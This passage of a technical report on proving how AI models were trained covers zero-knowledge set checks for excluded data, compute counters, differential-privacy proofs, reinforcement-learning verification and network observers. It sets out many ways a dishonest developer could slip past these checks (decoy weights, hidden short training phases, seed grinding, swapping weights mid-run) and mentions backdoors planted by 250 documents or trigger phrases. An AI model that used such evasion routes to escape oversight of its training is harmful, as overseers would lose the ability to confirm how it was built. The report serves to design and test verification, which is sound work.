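A newspaper may want evidence that a trainer did not use its archive. A plain Merkle root cannot show this efficiently, but a zero-knowledge set can. The cryptographers Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian described this type of commitment in 2003. *ZKSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) explains that it lets someone commit to a set and later prove whether any given item belongs to it. The proof reveals nothing else about the set, including its size.

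The construction gives every possible document a fixed place in a tree, determined by its hash. A document is absent if its place is empty. With three-bit hashes, the tree has eight places, from 000 to 111. Suppose the trainer's dataset has two documents, at 001 and 110, and the newspaper asks about an article whose hash is 011. The trainer opens the path from the root to 011 and shows that the place is empty. The trainer cannot hide the article elsewhere in the tree, because its hash allows only one place.

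A tree for real hashes is too large to build in full. The one in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, has 128 levels and therefore 2¹²⁸ places. The trainer builds only the branches that lead to its documents. Where a branch would lead only to empty places, such as all those that begin with 01, the trainer puts a special commitment that it can later open to any value. When the newspaper asks about 011, the trainer builds the missing part of the branch, ending in an empty place, and opens the special commitment to match.

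The trainer cannot use this freedom to lie. The branches to 001 and 110 consist of ordinary binding commitments, so the trainer cannot present those places as empty. A proof that a document is present must use ordinary commitments at every level, so the trainer cannot invent a document at 011 either.

Sorger and colleagues apply zero-knowledge sets to lists of software components. In their example, a hospital has just learned of a serious flaw in a common component and must decide whether to disconnect a clinical system. The hospital needs to know only whether the system contains that component, and the vendor may not want to reveal the rest of the list. In tests that included over 43,000 real component lists, creating the commitment, proving and verifying each took less than a second. A training dataset is far larger. By the storage formula Sharma gives, the tree takes up to 20 KB per document,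 or about 20 TB for the billion documents in the running example.

Two of the problems that Sorger and colleagues address would also arise with training data. The first is that a dishonest supplier could show different commitments to different customers, so the researchers have suppliers publish each commitment in a public log that nobody can rewrite. The second is that many proofs together reveal a lot, even though each reveals only one answer. A competitor that could ask about any document might check an entire web archive to work out which parts the trainer had used. A trainer could limit this by answering each newspaper only about its own articles.

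The set must also match the training data, or the trainer could commit to a set without the newspaper's articles and train on a dataset that includes them. To rule this out, the trainer can prove that every document under the dataset root is also in the set. Alternatively, the newspaper can supply a list of hashes, and the trainer can prove that no training document is on it. This is the hash blocklist from the section on filters, which would cost an estimated $135,000 for one billion documents. Proving that exact copies were excluded is affordable because checking whether two texts are identical takes only a simple comparison.

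### Matching training data against an owner's records

Sharma applies zero-knowledge sets to a case where the data owner and the trainer distrust each other. A bank whose customer records have leaked suspects that a financial technology company trained a credit-scoring model on them. To prove this, the bank would have to show the records to an auditor, which might itself violate European data protection law. The protocol avoids this disclosure:

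1. Before the training, the bank publishes a zero-knowledge-set commitment to its records.
2. The company commits to its training data, trains the model and proves each training step.
3. For every training record, the auditor derives a lookup key from the company's public commitment and checks a proof of whether that key belongs to the bank's set.

The auditor learns which positions in the training data hold the bank's records, but not what the records contain. Only someone with the secrets behind a zero-knowledge set can answer queries about it, so the bank must take part in the third step or give those secrets to someone who does.

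The protocol covers linear and logistic regression, two simple models with one weight per feature. On a public dataset of credit card clients, with up to 256 records per batch and 23 features, Sharma reports about 3 seconds to prove a training step and half a second to check it. Each step's proof was about 80 KB. Each lookup added 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds. At that rate, lookups for a billion documents would take 52 days on one machine and produce 20 TB of proofs. The audits identified every record from the bank and wrongly matched none of the others, whatever the mixture.

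For logistic regression, the proof replaces the sigmoid, the function that turns a score x into a probability, with the formula 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48. The formula stays within 0.03 of the sigmoid only for scores between about −1.8 and 1.8, not between −5 and 5 as Sharma states. At x = 5 it gives −0.85, while the true value is 0.99. The proof therefore closely matches ordinary logistic regression only while the scores stay small.

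A more serious gap is that the company commits to the data twice, and nothing in the protocol forces the two commitments to contain the same data. One is by column (all incomes, all credit limits) for the training proof, and the other is by row (one customer at a time) for the lookups. A dishonest company could train on the stolen records in the column commitment and list harmless ones in the row commitment. Sharma acknowledges that the protocol only assumes the two match, and calls closing this gap the most urgent future work.

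The lookup also requires the bank and the company to derive the same key from the same record, so neither can mix in a secret random string. Anyone who knows most of a customer's data could therefore guess the rest and check each guess against the published keys.

Private set intersection, an alternative that Sharma discusses, lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the others. Current systems can compare two sets of a million items in under six seconds. But the method leaves no evidence that an auditor could check months later, and it doesn't prove that the set a company enters is the data it trained on.

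### Paraphrases, translations and near-duplicates

The company could defeat the bank's check by adding one cent to every balance, which would change every key. Likewise, a trainer could change one comma in each newspaper article it uses, then truthfully prove that no training document is identical to the original. Exact matching also misses copies when the trainer is honest, because web pages often repeat an article with a different headline or quote half of it.

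To exclude such copies, the parties need a rule for what counts as similar. One common rule splits each text into all its sequences of five consecutive words and measures the overlap

J = (sequences in both texts) / (sequences in either text)

An article of 800 words has 796 five-word sequences. If a trainer replaces every twentieth word, it destroys 200 of them and leaves 596. The altered article also has 200 new sequences, so the two versions share 596 of 996 distinct sequences, and J = 596/996, or about 0.6.

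Computing J for every pair would be far too expensive. One billion training documents and an archive of two million articles form 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Even at only 1,000 constraints per pair, the proof would cost over $1 billion at the prices used above. A technique called MinHash avoids most of the comparisons. It hashes all the sequences in a text and keeps only the smallest hash. Two texts have the same smallest hash with probability J, because every sequence in either text is equally likely to produce it. If the trainer repeats this with 100 different hash functions, sorts the results into 20 groups of five, and flags a document when any whole group matches an article, the chance of catching a copy is

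P(caught) = 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

Each group is now an exact value that the trainer can look up in a list, so a proof can handle it like a blocklist.

| Change to an 800-word article | Overlap J | Chance that the rule catches it |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 0.99 | almost 100% |
| Every 20th word replaced | 0.60 | 80% |
| Every 8th word replaced | 0.23 | 1% |
| Translated into Finnish | 0 | 0% |

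A looser rule would catch more copies but also flag more texts that aren't copies. Two newspaper reports on the same press release might have an overlap of 0.3, and the rule above would already flag one such pair in twenty. A language model that compares meanings could recognise the Finnish translation, but it might also flag every other report of the same event. Proving its results would also take much more computation.

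A similarity rule is therefore a filter and has the weaknesses described in the previous section. The newspaper can get a proof that the rule flagged nothing, but it needs separate tests to learn how many rewritten articles the rule misses.

### Source quotas and licence policies

Some policies limit a source instead of excluding it. The fine-tuning system of Akgül and colleagues, whose proofs of weight updates an earlier section described, can enforce such limits. Each document's entry in the hash tree includes a source, a licence, a record of the preprocessing and a policy category. Before training, the trainer publishes the hash of a policy that lists the permitted licences and a limit for each category. The proof then shows for every epoch (a full pass through the training programme's data) that

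Σ M · e(t) ≤ γ

where e(t) marks the documents read at step t, M assigns each document to a category, and γ contains the limits. In the experiments, the limits per epoch included 12,000 general documents, 900 on finance and 600 on medicine. The verifier learns that the totals stayed within the limits, but not which documents the trainer read. Hiding the selection made each proof take 6.4 per cent longer. An auditor can also ask the trainer to reveal the total for a sensitive category, such as medical data.

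Akgül and colleagues report that no run exceeded a quota, but this is weak evidence because their software aborts any run that does. In a more demanding test, they simulated 200 participants training a model jointly, some of them using forbidden data. Checks on 10 per cent of the steps detected this with over 99 per cent probability within two rounds. But the researchers do not name the base model or the proof software, so the results would be hard to reproduce.

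Akgül and colleagues say they implemented and tested the quota checks, but the trainer only asserts that the labels are correct. It writes the source and licence labels itself, and no outside party signs them. If it labels a pirated novel as freely licensed, the novel counts as permitted and the proof is still valid. Akgül and colleagues say that violations are "cryptographically impossible to hide", but this applies only to violations that the labels reveal. Honest trainers also make labelling mistakes. Akgül and colleagues cite an audit by Shayne Longpre and others that found ambiguous or missing licence information across widely used datasets.

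If the publisher signs the licence terms along with the root of its archive, the proof can check the policy against those terms instead of the trainer's label. The proof still could not check conditions that depend on what the trainer does after training, such as a ban on commercial use or a requirement to credit the writer.

A hospital can sign a statement that its patients consented, and a proof can show that the statement covers every record, but only the hospital knows whether it asked them. If a patient later withdraws consent, Akgül and colleagues propose that the trainer repeat the affected steps without the patient's records and prove the new result, but they report no test of this. Repeating the steps could also take a lot of computation, because removing a record from one step changes the starting weights of every later step.

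The labels a model learns from, such as the diagnosis attached to a scan, have the same weakness. The commitment prevents the trainer from changing a diagnosis later, but if the radiologist mistook a tumour for a harmless cyst, the proof will still pass with the wrong label.

The table below applies when a training proof links the committed dataset to the model and the trainer used no documents outside that dataset.

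| Claim | What a proof can establish | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed source | Every document lies under a root signed with an accepted key | The signer, to be honest about the origin |
| Licence | The signed terms permit training | The licensor, to own the rights it grants |
| Consent | A signed statement of consent covers every record | The organisation that asked the people concerned |
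| Exact exclusion | No training document is identical to one on the list | The owner of the list, to have made it complete |
| Near-duplicate exclusion | A named similarity rule flagged no document | The list's owner, and whoever tested the rule's errors |
| True labels | The labels have not changed since the commitment | The people who assigned the labels |

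## Which claims about the training procedure can be proven?

A developer might announce that it has paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, or that its automated graders never see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Outsiders have to take such regime claims on trust, because neither the training data nor the finished weights reliably show how the model was trained. Balan and colleagues describe the same problem in outsourced training, where the paying customer needs to verify that the contractor used the agreed parameters, process and dataset.

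### From a regime claim to a predicate

In the June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the training specification is a machine-readable file that lists every operation in one complete training step. The proof checker rejects any operation outside a fixed vocabulary. A regime claim is then a condition on this hidden file, on the run record, or on both.

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| "We used AdamW" | The optimiser field contains AdamW, with constants in the agreed range |
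| "The model only learned to predict text" | Every declared step computes the next-token loss on documents under the dataset root |
| "We trained for at most 100,000 steps" | The run record has at most 100,000 entries |
| "We used at most 10^25 FLOP" | The FLOP of all declared steps add up to at most 10^25 |
| "We trained from scratch" | A named random generator and a committed seed produce the starting weights |

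The step limit needs no zero-knowledge proof, because anyone can count the entries in the run record. The claim that the model was trained from scratch matters for counting compute, since a developer could start from a model on which it had already spent 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention checking the starting weights as a later upgrade but have not worked it out.

The absence of reinforcement learning is harder to define. In its simplest form, the model writes an answer a to a prompt, receives a reward r, and the trainer moves the weights in the direction

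r · ∇ log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the model gives this answer. Ordinary text prediction on the same answer moves the weights in the direction ∇ log p(a). If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, reinforcement learning makes the same update as text prediction on the correct answers alone. The developer could therefore have an earlier model write a million answers, keep the correct ones, and add them to its dataset before committing to it. The condition for "only learned to predict text" would hold, although the training would have much the same effect as a round of reinforcement learning. To exclude this, the verifier would also need a provenance claim about who or what wrote the documents.

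A proof can only partly establish the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. If every entry in the run record has a trustworthy date, a proof can show that a declared run contains no reinforcement learning steps in those weeks, but it cannot rule them out in a run that has no record.

### The running compute counter

To enforce a compute limit, the trainer first calculates the FLOP of a step from the dimensions in the specification. Multiplying a 2,048-by-16,384 matrix by a 16,384-by-16,384 one takes 5.5 × 10^11 multiplications and about as many additions, or 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP. The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size, which brings the total to 3.3 × 10^12. Adding up all the operations gives F(t), the FLOP of step t. Each step proof then carries a public counter C and shows that

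- C(t) = C(t−1) + F(t)
- C(t) ≤ L, where L is the published limit

This adds fewer than 100 constraints to a step proof. The same method can limit any quantity that only grows, such as the number of tokens or reinforcement learning steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that a trainer cannot exceed the limit without breaking the proof system. This is true of the declared total if every step has a proof, but their audits prove only a sample of the steps. If the developer in the running example has 1,000 of its 100,000 steps checked, no proof covers the additions at the other 99,000.

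Proving all the additions would close this gap with little computation. At 100 constraints each, they would require 10 million constraints, which would take about ten seconds to prove on one GPU at the speed the design assumes, plus some hashing to link them. If all steps have the same size, a single multiplication gives the same sum.

A more serious gap is that the counter does not measure what the chips do. It adds 10^20 FLOP for each declared step, even if the GPUs secretly perform twice as many. Only the checks that compare a step with its specification can reveal the difference. If the developer doubles the work in 5,000 steps, it exceeds a limit of 10^25 FLOP by 5 per cent, and the probability that 1,000 random checks miss all of those steps is about 5 × 10^−23. If it packs the same excess into 50 steps that each do 101 times the declared work, that probability rises to about 61 per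 cent. But those steps would take about 100 times as long, which a network observer should notice.

### Why compute claims are cheap to check

A trainer that wants to appear to be below a compute threshold has to hide something large: a bigger model, more data or more steps. A bigger model differs from its specification at every step, so the verifier can find the difference by checking any one step.

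Suppose the trainer declares weight matrices with 16,384 columns but uses 20,000. The first weight in the second row is then number 20,001 in the list, instead of number 16,385, where the declared width would put it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore expect the trainer to fail as soon as it has to open a single starting weight at its declared place. This works if the trainer committed to the weights it actually uses, but a more careful cheat would commit to a decoy model of the declared width. To expose the decoy, the verifier has to compare a training step with the network observer's record, because the wide model sends different messages between the machines.

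A model with too many layers leaves three traces. If the trainer declares 126 layers and runs 140,

- the declared output stage takes its input from layer 126, but the trainer computed the real loss from the output of layer 140;
- the gradient that reaches layer 126 has passed through 14 undeclared layers, so it does not match the specification;
- the machines exchange more data than 126 layers require.

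The network observer can detect extra training steps without cryptography by counting the rounds of communication and comparing the number with the length of the run record. This works only if every step sends data between servers, because the observers in this design cannot see traffic between GPUs inside one server. Ten of the batch comparisons described earlier detect a doubling of the data with 99.9 per cent probability.

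Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute claim costs $15,000 to $25,000. About $14,000 of that goes to proving one full step before the run. The ten batch comparisons cost about $12 each, and counting the rounds costs almost nothing. Checking the whole procedure without assuming a particular form of cheating would require proving 500 to 1,000 full steps, which would cost $7 million to $14 million.

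The cheap package's only full check happens before the run begins, so a developer could perform it honestly and add 14 layers afterwards. The batch comparisons cover only the input of the first layer and would not reveal the change, so the verifier would have to rely on the volume of network traffic to detect it. Checking the last declared layer and the output stage at ten random steps would close most of this gap. At the design's price of about $60 for one layer in one direction, this would add perhaps $1,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the larger budget as their default, partly because a formal analysis might reveal cases that the cheap checks miss.

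They expect claims about the finer details of the regime, like the filter claims, to need close to 500 full steps. If a trainer replaces the declared loss with a different one for part of the run, the matrices keep their shape, the machines exchange the same number of messages, and the run record has the right length. Only the numbers in the tensors differ, so the verifier has to recompute some of them to detect the change.

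### Short training phases

If a developer secretly reintroduces laboratory protocols for ten steps, as in the earlier example, 1,000 full checks would probably miss it. Longer hidden phases are easier to catch. For a run of 100,000 steps, the probabilities of missing a hidden phase are as follows:

| Length of the hidden phase | Chance that 1,000 random checks miss it |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% |
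| 100 steps | 37% |
| 500 steps | 0.7% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.004% |

To catch a ten-step phase with 99 per cent probability, the verifier would have to check about 37,000 different steps. At $14,000 each, that would cost over $500 million, five times as much as the training run.

The verifier could concentrate its checks near the end of the run, where a short phase would do most harm. Later training tends to weaken what a model learned earlier, so a trainer hiding such a phase would probably put it there. If the verifier uses 500 of its checks on the last 1,000 steps, it misses a ten-step phase there only about once in 1,000 attempts. But that leaves 500 checks for the other 99,000 steps, where it misses a ten-step phase about 95 per cent of the time. A trainer that knows how the checks are divided can move the phase earlier and accept that its effect may fade.

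### Differentially private training

Researchers have made the most progress with proofs that training protected the privacy of the people in the data. A model can memorise its training data, and an attacker may be able to tell whether a certain person's record was in it, or even reconstruct the record. Differential privacy limits this risk. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible models,

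Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Apart from the small allowance δ, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 per cent when ε = 0.1, and can multiply it by at most about 18.5 when ε = 2.92.

The privacy guarantee covers all the models that the training could have produced, so the evidence for it has to come from the training procedure, not from examining the one model that resulted. Attacks on a finished model can only establish a lower bound on the privacy loss, whereas the guarantee requires an upper bound.

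The standard procedure, called DP-SGD, changes a training step in two places. The trainer computes a separate gradient g for each record and shortens it if its length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit C. It then averages the shortened gradients and adds random noise n, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC:

- ĝ = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)
- w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (average of all ĝ + n)

With C = 10, a gradient of length 25 shrinks to length 10. No single record can then move the weights very far, and the noise hides most of its remaining influence. Clipping and noise usually make the model less accurate, so a company has a motive to leave them out. Shamsabadi (2024), in *Brave Research and academic collaborators design a new framework*, adds that a company may also break its promise by accident, because errors in such code are hard to detect.

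Shamsabadi and his co-authors built Confidential-DPproof to address both problems. The trainer announces the privacy guarantee it intends to meet and agrees with an auditor on the algorithm and its settings. The two then run a zero-knowledge protocol, and the trainer receives a certificate for the guarantee.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitor to Confidential-DPproof. According to the paper, Confidential-DPproof treats the whole run as one large calculation, so its proof grows with the number of steps, and it convinces only the auditor who took part. VeriDP instead proves each step and folds the proofs into one that anybody can check. The proof for each step must show that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the trainer correctly computed the gradients, shortened and averaged them, added the noise and updated the weights.

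To prove that the noise is right, VeriDP makes it a fixed function of a secret seed. A hash function turns the seed into two numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1, and the Box–Muller formula turns these into a normally distributed value:

n = σC · √(−2 ln U₁) · cos(2πU₂)

If σC = 11, U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.125, the noise is about 9.2. The proof can repeat this calculation without revealing the seed. It replaces the logarithm and the square root with short polynomials and looks up the cosine in a table of 256 entries.

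Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that these approximations add only a negligible amount to δ. Their argument relies on total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. The total variation distance between a continuous normal distribution and noise that can take only finitely many values is always the maximum possible, so the argument does not establish the guarantee.

They tested VeriDP on three image classifiers, using one processor core and proving 20 steps for each.

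| Model | Weights | Proving time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, handwritten digits | 101,770 | 53 seconds | 0.4 GB |
| Four-layer convolutional network, handwritten digits | 421,642 | 218 seconds | 0.8 GB |
| ResNet-18, small colour photographs | 11.2 million | 86 minutes | 4.3 GB |

Each final proof was about 4 KB, and checking it took 2 to 5 milliseconds. All three runs had ε = 2.92, because ε depends on the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps, but not on the model. The reported times per image imply 32 images per step, so each proof covered only 640 images. At the same speed, proving one pass of ResNet-18 through all 50,000 training images would take nearly five days. In a separate comparison on linear and logistic regression, VeriDP was sometimes slower than Confidential-DPproof with batches of two records, but faster with larger batches.

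It is unclear whether the tested software covers the whole protocol. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list four proofs per step, for shortening the gradients, averaging them, adding noise and updating the weights. They count the forward and backward passes under "other" proving time but do not say whether a proof covers the computation of the gradients. If none does, a trainer could enter any vector as the gradient of a patient's record, including one that contains information about other patients. Shortening each vector would then not limit each patient's influence.

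A trainer could also mix the records before committing to them. If it copied one patient's history into 100 records, every record would pass the checks, but that patient could influence the model up to 100 times as much as the guarantee assumes. Shamsabadi suggests that Confidential-DPproof could be extended with a proof against such manipulation.

A verifier also needs to check the value of ε. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write in one place that VeriDP builds the privacy accounting into the proof, and in another that the accounting is not certified. A verifier can calculate ε from the public settings, but the usual formula assumes that the trainer draws its batches at random. VeriDP's checks show that a batch belongs to the dataset, but not that the trainer chose it at random.

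### Fixing the randomness in advance

Differential privacy also assumes that chance alone determines the noise. Suppose a trainer trains a model with each of 1,000 seeds and publishes the most accurate one. The proof for that model is valid, because its noise follows correctly from its seed. But the trainer selected the noise after seeing how it interacted with the data, so the formula for ε no longer applies. Abdolmaleki and colleagues call this seed grinding.

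In VeriDP, the trainer picks a secret number k, publishes a commitment Com(k), and computes the seed

s = k ⊕ H(Com(k), context)

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they differ. The context contains a run identifier, the step number, the batch number and the dataset root. The trainer must keep k secret, because anyone who could compute the noise could also subtract it. Once Com(k) is public, the trainer cannot change the seed of any step.

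Abdolmaleki and colleagues claim that this prevents seed grinding, but it does so only after the trainer has published the commitment. Before that, the trainer can compute the seeds for as many values of k as it likes, run the training with each, and commit to the one it prefers. For practical use, they recommend adding outside randomness to the context, such as the output of a public random-number service. This solves the problem if the outside number appears only after the commitment. They say Confidential-DPproof already has such a safeguard, because the auditor helps generate the seed.

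Even with outside randomness, a trainer that dislikes its result could abandon the run and register a new one. The verifier therefore needs a public list of every run the trainer started, including unfinished ones. The same concern applies to the seeds that set the data order and starting weights of a large language model, although each new attempt may require another full training run.

### What reinforcement learning adds

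Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their protocol for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In this phase, the dataset root fixes every document before the first training step. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. A grader scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The trainer cannot commit to these training texts in advance because the model writes them during the run.

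A proof must first establish that the model generated the rollouts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number selects one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a random number of 0.72 selects the second. Unless a seed fixes the random numbers, almost any text is a possible output, and a trainer could present text written by hand as a rollout. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore put the sampling seeds and settings into the specification, so that the committed weights and the seed allow only one answer to each prompt. Rerunning the model must reproduce the rollout exactly, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and, with it, the rest of the answer.

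Many methods also use a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and penalise the model being trained for moving too far from it. A trainer that could swap the reference model could pull the trained model towards a different model's behaviour. The specification must therefore include a commitment to the reference model, which the proofs of pre-training can cover.

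PPO, a widely used method, adds another condition. It compares each token's probability before and after an update, and ignores some tokens whose probability has already changed too much. If the limit is 20 per cent and the probability of a token in a well-rewarded answer has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, that token no longer contributes to the gradient. Which tokens count therefore depends on the data, so the proof has to check the condition for every token it samples.

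The grader is often a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments to predict which answers people prefer. A trainer could build almost any preference into the reward model, so if the claim covers it, the verifier also needs that model's own training specification, dataset root and run record.

Rule-based rewards avoid this. For a mathematics problem, the grader can compare the answer with the known solution or run a formal proof checker, and for a programming task it can run tests. Such a rule is a short, deterministic program that fits into the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend extending their protocol first to this kind of training, in the style of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely through rule-based rewards. The verifier would still need proofs of the rollouts and the updates.

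A prototype exists for one component, proving reward-model scores. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) prove the scores of reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Their system links each score to a particular request and a committed model, which prevents a trainer from attaching a good answer's high score to a bad answer. In their comparison, a general-purpose proof of the calculation remained valid after six kinds of substitution in the details of the request or service, while their system rejected all six.

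Producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds for inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens, and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds. If a training step scored 1,000 answers, proving the scores alone at 206 seconds each would take about 57 hours on the same hardware. The system converts the reward model to whole numbers, and the converted model agreed with the original on 93.5 to 99 per cent of the pairs of answers compared. As with a data filter, a trainer could avoid this mismatch by also using the whole-number version during training.

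Liao and colleagues do not prove any updates to the trained model. Proving an update requires a proof of backpropagation, and none exists yet for full-size language models in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the parts that a proof of reinforcement learning would need, but do not estimate the resources it would require. Their compute counter would also have to include the computation used to generate rollouts, which a count of weight updates leaves out.

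The claim about the chain of thought could be written as a predicate requiring that the grader's input is the model's output with everything between the reasoning markers removed. Deleting marked text is easy to prove, but the proofs of Liao and colleagues begin after the text has been converted to numbers inside the reward model, so they would not show which text the grader received. The predicate would also allow a model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, passing it to the grader. Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, rewarding the answer can change the reasoning even if the grader never receives it.

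## How could a verifier detect training that was never declared?

A valid proof covers only the training steps in the run record, so a verifier also needs evidence that nothing else shaped the model. Suppose the developer in the running example has proven its 100,000 steps on one billion filtered documents. Hazardous biology texts could still have reached the deployed model in four ways:

- The developer mixed them into the declared run.
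- The starting weights came from an earlier run that included them.
- The developer fine-tuned the model on them after the proof.
- The deployed model came from another run altogether.

If the developer mixed extra texts into the declared training, some of the declared steps are false, and the verifier can find them by checking enough steps. But earlier training, later fine-tuning or a substituted model can leave every declared step correct, in which case the verifier would find nothing by checking more steps.

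### Extra data during the run

The spot check that compares the first layer's input with the declared documents works best against large additions. If the run reads α times as many documents as the developer declared, a document picked at random from everything the model read is a declared one with probability 1/α. All of Q independent openings land on declared documents with probability (1/α)^Q, so the probability of detection is

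P(detect) = 1 − α^(−Q)

For a 99 per cent chance of detection, the verifier needs Q = ln(100) / ln(α) openings, rounded up.

| Actual data ÷ declared data (α) | Undeclared share of what the model read | Openings for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 7 |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 49 |
| 1.00000025 | 0.000025% | 18.4 million |

The last row represents 250 extra documents in a billion. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. At the June 2026 design's ceiling of $12 per opening, 18.4 million openings would cost about $220 million. Most of that is for recomputing matrix products, which this comparison doesn't need, so the real cost would probably be much lower.

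These openings miss extra documents that enter only through the gradient, and detecting those requires a full check of the step. If the developer spreads 250 extra documents over 250 steps, 1,000 random full checks have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of those steps. If it puts all 250 into a single step, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

### Network observers

The trainer writes the whole run record itself, so the June 2026 design adds the network observer's record of the messages between the machines.

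Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer network split across two machines. In every step, the first machine sends its layer's output forward and the second sends a gradient back. The observer on the link between them hashes both messages. In a later spot check, the trainer opens one number from the first layer's output under its own root, opens the corresponding bytes in the forward message under the observer's root, and proves that the two are equal. Training on different documents would have produced different messages.

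The observer does not record activity inside a single server, where the GPUs exchange data over their own links. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues ran the 7-billion-weight model in their speed measurements on eight GPUs joined by such links, so a developer could fine-tune a model of that size on hazardous texts without the observer recording it. The observer also covers only the cluster it is attached to.

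The design includes two versions of the device. In the stronger one, the verifier owns a passive tap and installs it on the cables. In the weaker one, the trainer's existing network cards compute the hashes with signed software. Trainers could adopt the weaker version sooner, but an attacker who tampered with the software or the supply chain could falsify the results. The researchers consider physical taps necessary for any agreement that must hold against well-resourced opponents.

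In both versions, somebody has to hold a secret key. Plain hashes would let the verifier test guesses about the messages, so the device computes a keyed hash,

h(t) = F(K, traffic at step t)

and the verifier must not know K, even if it owns the device. In the basic design, K stays with the trainer and the device. But anyone who holds K can compute a valid hash for traffic that never crossed the cable, so the verifier has to trust that the published hashes really come from the device.

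If the trainer broke into the device or colluded with whoever maintains it, the device could confirm an invented run or leave out the messages of an undeclared one. Proofs of individual steps would remain valid, but the verifier would lose its independent count of the steps and its evidence that the run took place on those machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this problem open. Moving K into a protected chip would help, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

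Several parts of the observer also don't exist yet. The design calls for an open, formally verified tap that can hash at least 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card reaches about 10 gigabytes per second. The layout of the messages depends on the settings of NVIDIA's communication software, so there is no stable rule for which bytes carry which number. Training spread over several data centres is also harder to observe, because different companies may control the links between them.

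### Starting weights that carry earlier training

A run record begins with a commitment to the starting weights, which fixes them but does not show where they came from. The developer could train a model on the unfiltered documents, commit to the result as its starting weights, and then honestly train for 100,000 steps on the filtered ones. It could even declare a finished model as the starting point and hardly train it further.

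The loss at the first step gives a rough indication of whether the model had already been trained. A model with random weights assigns every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss is close to ln(100,000), or about 11.5. A trained model's loss is far lower. The trainer could prove the first loss to the verifier, but this would catch only careless cheating. A trainer that replaced just the output layer with random numbers would also start with a high loss, while the other layers kept their trained weights.

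A better method is to leave the trainer no choice of starting weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive them from the dataset. The trainer hashes each document d, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number r of its own choice, and hashes the result:

s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

A public random-number generator turns the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The number r lets the trainer repeat an experiment with a different seed. Because nobody can predict the output of a hash function, the trainer cannot choose a seed that produces weights it has already trained. Training changes almost every weight, so a verifier would detect an earlier run by recomputing a small random sample of the starting weights from the seed.

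The seed also ties the run to one dataset. Changing a single comma in one document changes the starting weights and the reading order, so the trainer cannot finish a run and then find a harmless dataset that fits the same record. This protection mattered because researchers had already forged records under earlier schemes, known as proof of learning.

To add such a check to the June 2026 design, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would need exact public rules for turning random numbers into weights, including the number format, the rounding and the method for sampling from a normal distribution. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model rather than from weights generated from a seed, so the verifier also needs the run record of that model and of any model before it, back to one that started from a seed.

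### Later fine-tuning and substituted models

When a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can compute their Merkle root and compare it with the root at the end of the run record. Even one extra training step would make the two roots differ.

But an honest developer would usually fail this test, because developers normally train a model further after the main run, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They also often round its weights to fewer digits so that it runs faster. The verifier therefore needs a run record for each later phase, starting from the weights that the previous phase produced. A proof can cover rounding, which is a fixed calculation, but no working proof exists yet for reinforcement learning.

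Many developers keep their weights secret and serve the model only over the internet. In that case the verifier could ask ordinary questions, save the answers, and later demand a proof that some of them came from the committed weights. The developer would have to commit to the random seed, as with rollouts in reinforcement learning. The proof could then check the whole answer in a single pass through the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the fastest existing system takes 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The system uses fixed-point arithmetic, so even an honest developer's answers might not always match the system's results.

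If secret fine-tuning changes a model's answers to 5 per cent of the questions, a verifier who asks 90 at random has a 99 per cent chance of detecting it. If it changes only the answers to questions that contain a certain trigger phrase, ordinary questions will almost never reveal it. Testing one model this way also gives no information about a second model that the developer uses internally or sells to a single customer.

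Replacing the whole model is more expensive than fine-tuning it, because the developer has to pay for both the declared run and the hidden one. A large run is also hard to hide. Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B, and those GPUs would have had to exchange data across a network throughout the run.

A trainer could avoid a mismatch at the end by switching models partway through the declared run. At one step, it replaces the weights with the hidden model's and then continues honestly. The final weights match the record, and only one step in 100,000 is false, so random checks would almost certainly miss it.

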